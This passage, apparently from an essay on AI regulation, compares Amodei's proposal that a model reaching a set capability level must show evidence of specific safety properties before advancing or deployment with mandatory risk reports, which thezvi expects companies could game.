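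Amodei's earlier checkpoint proposal deals with this better. A model that reached a set level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. Regulators would have to decide which properties to require and what counts as evidence. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but expects that a company determined to game one could do so fairly easily.
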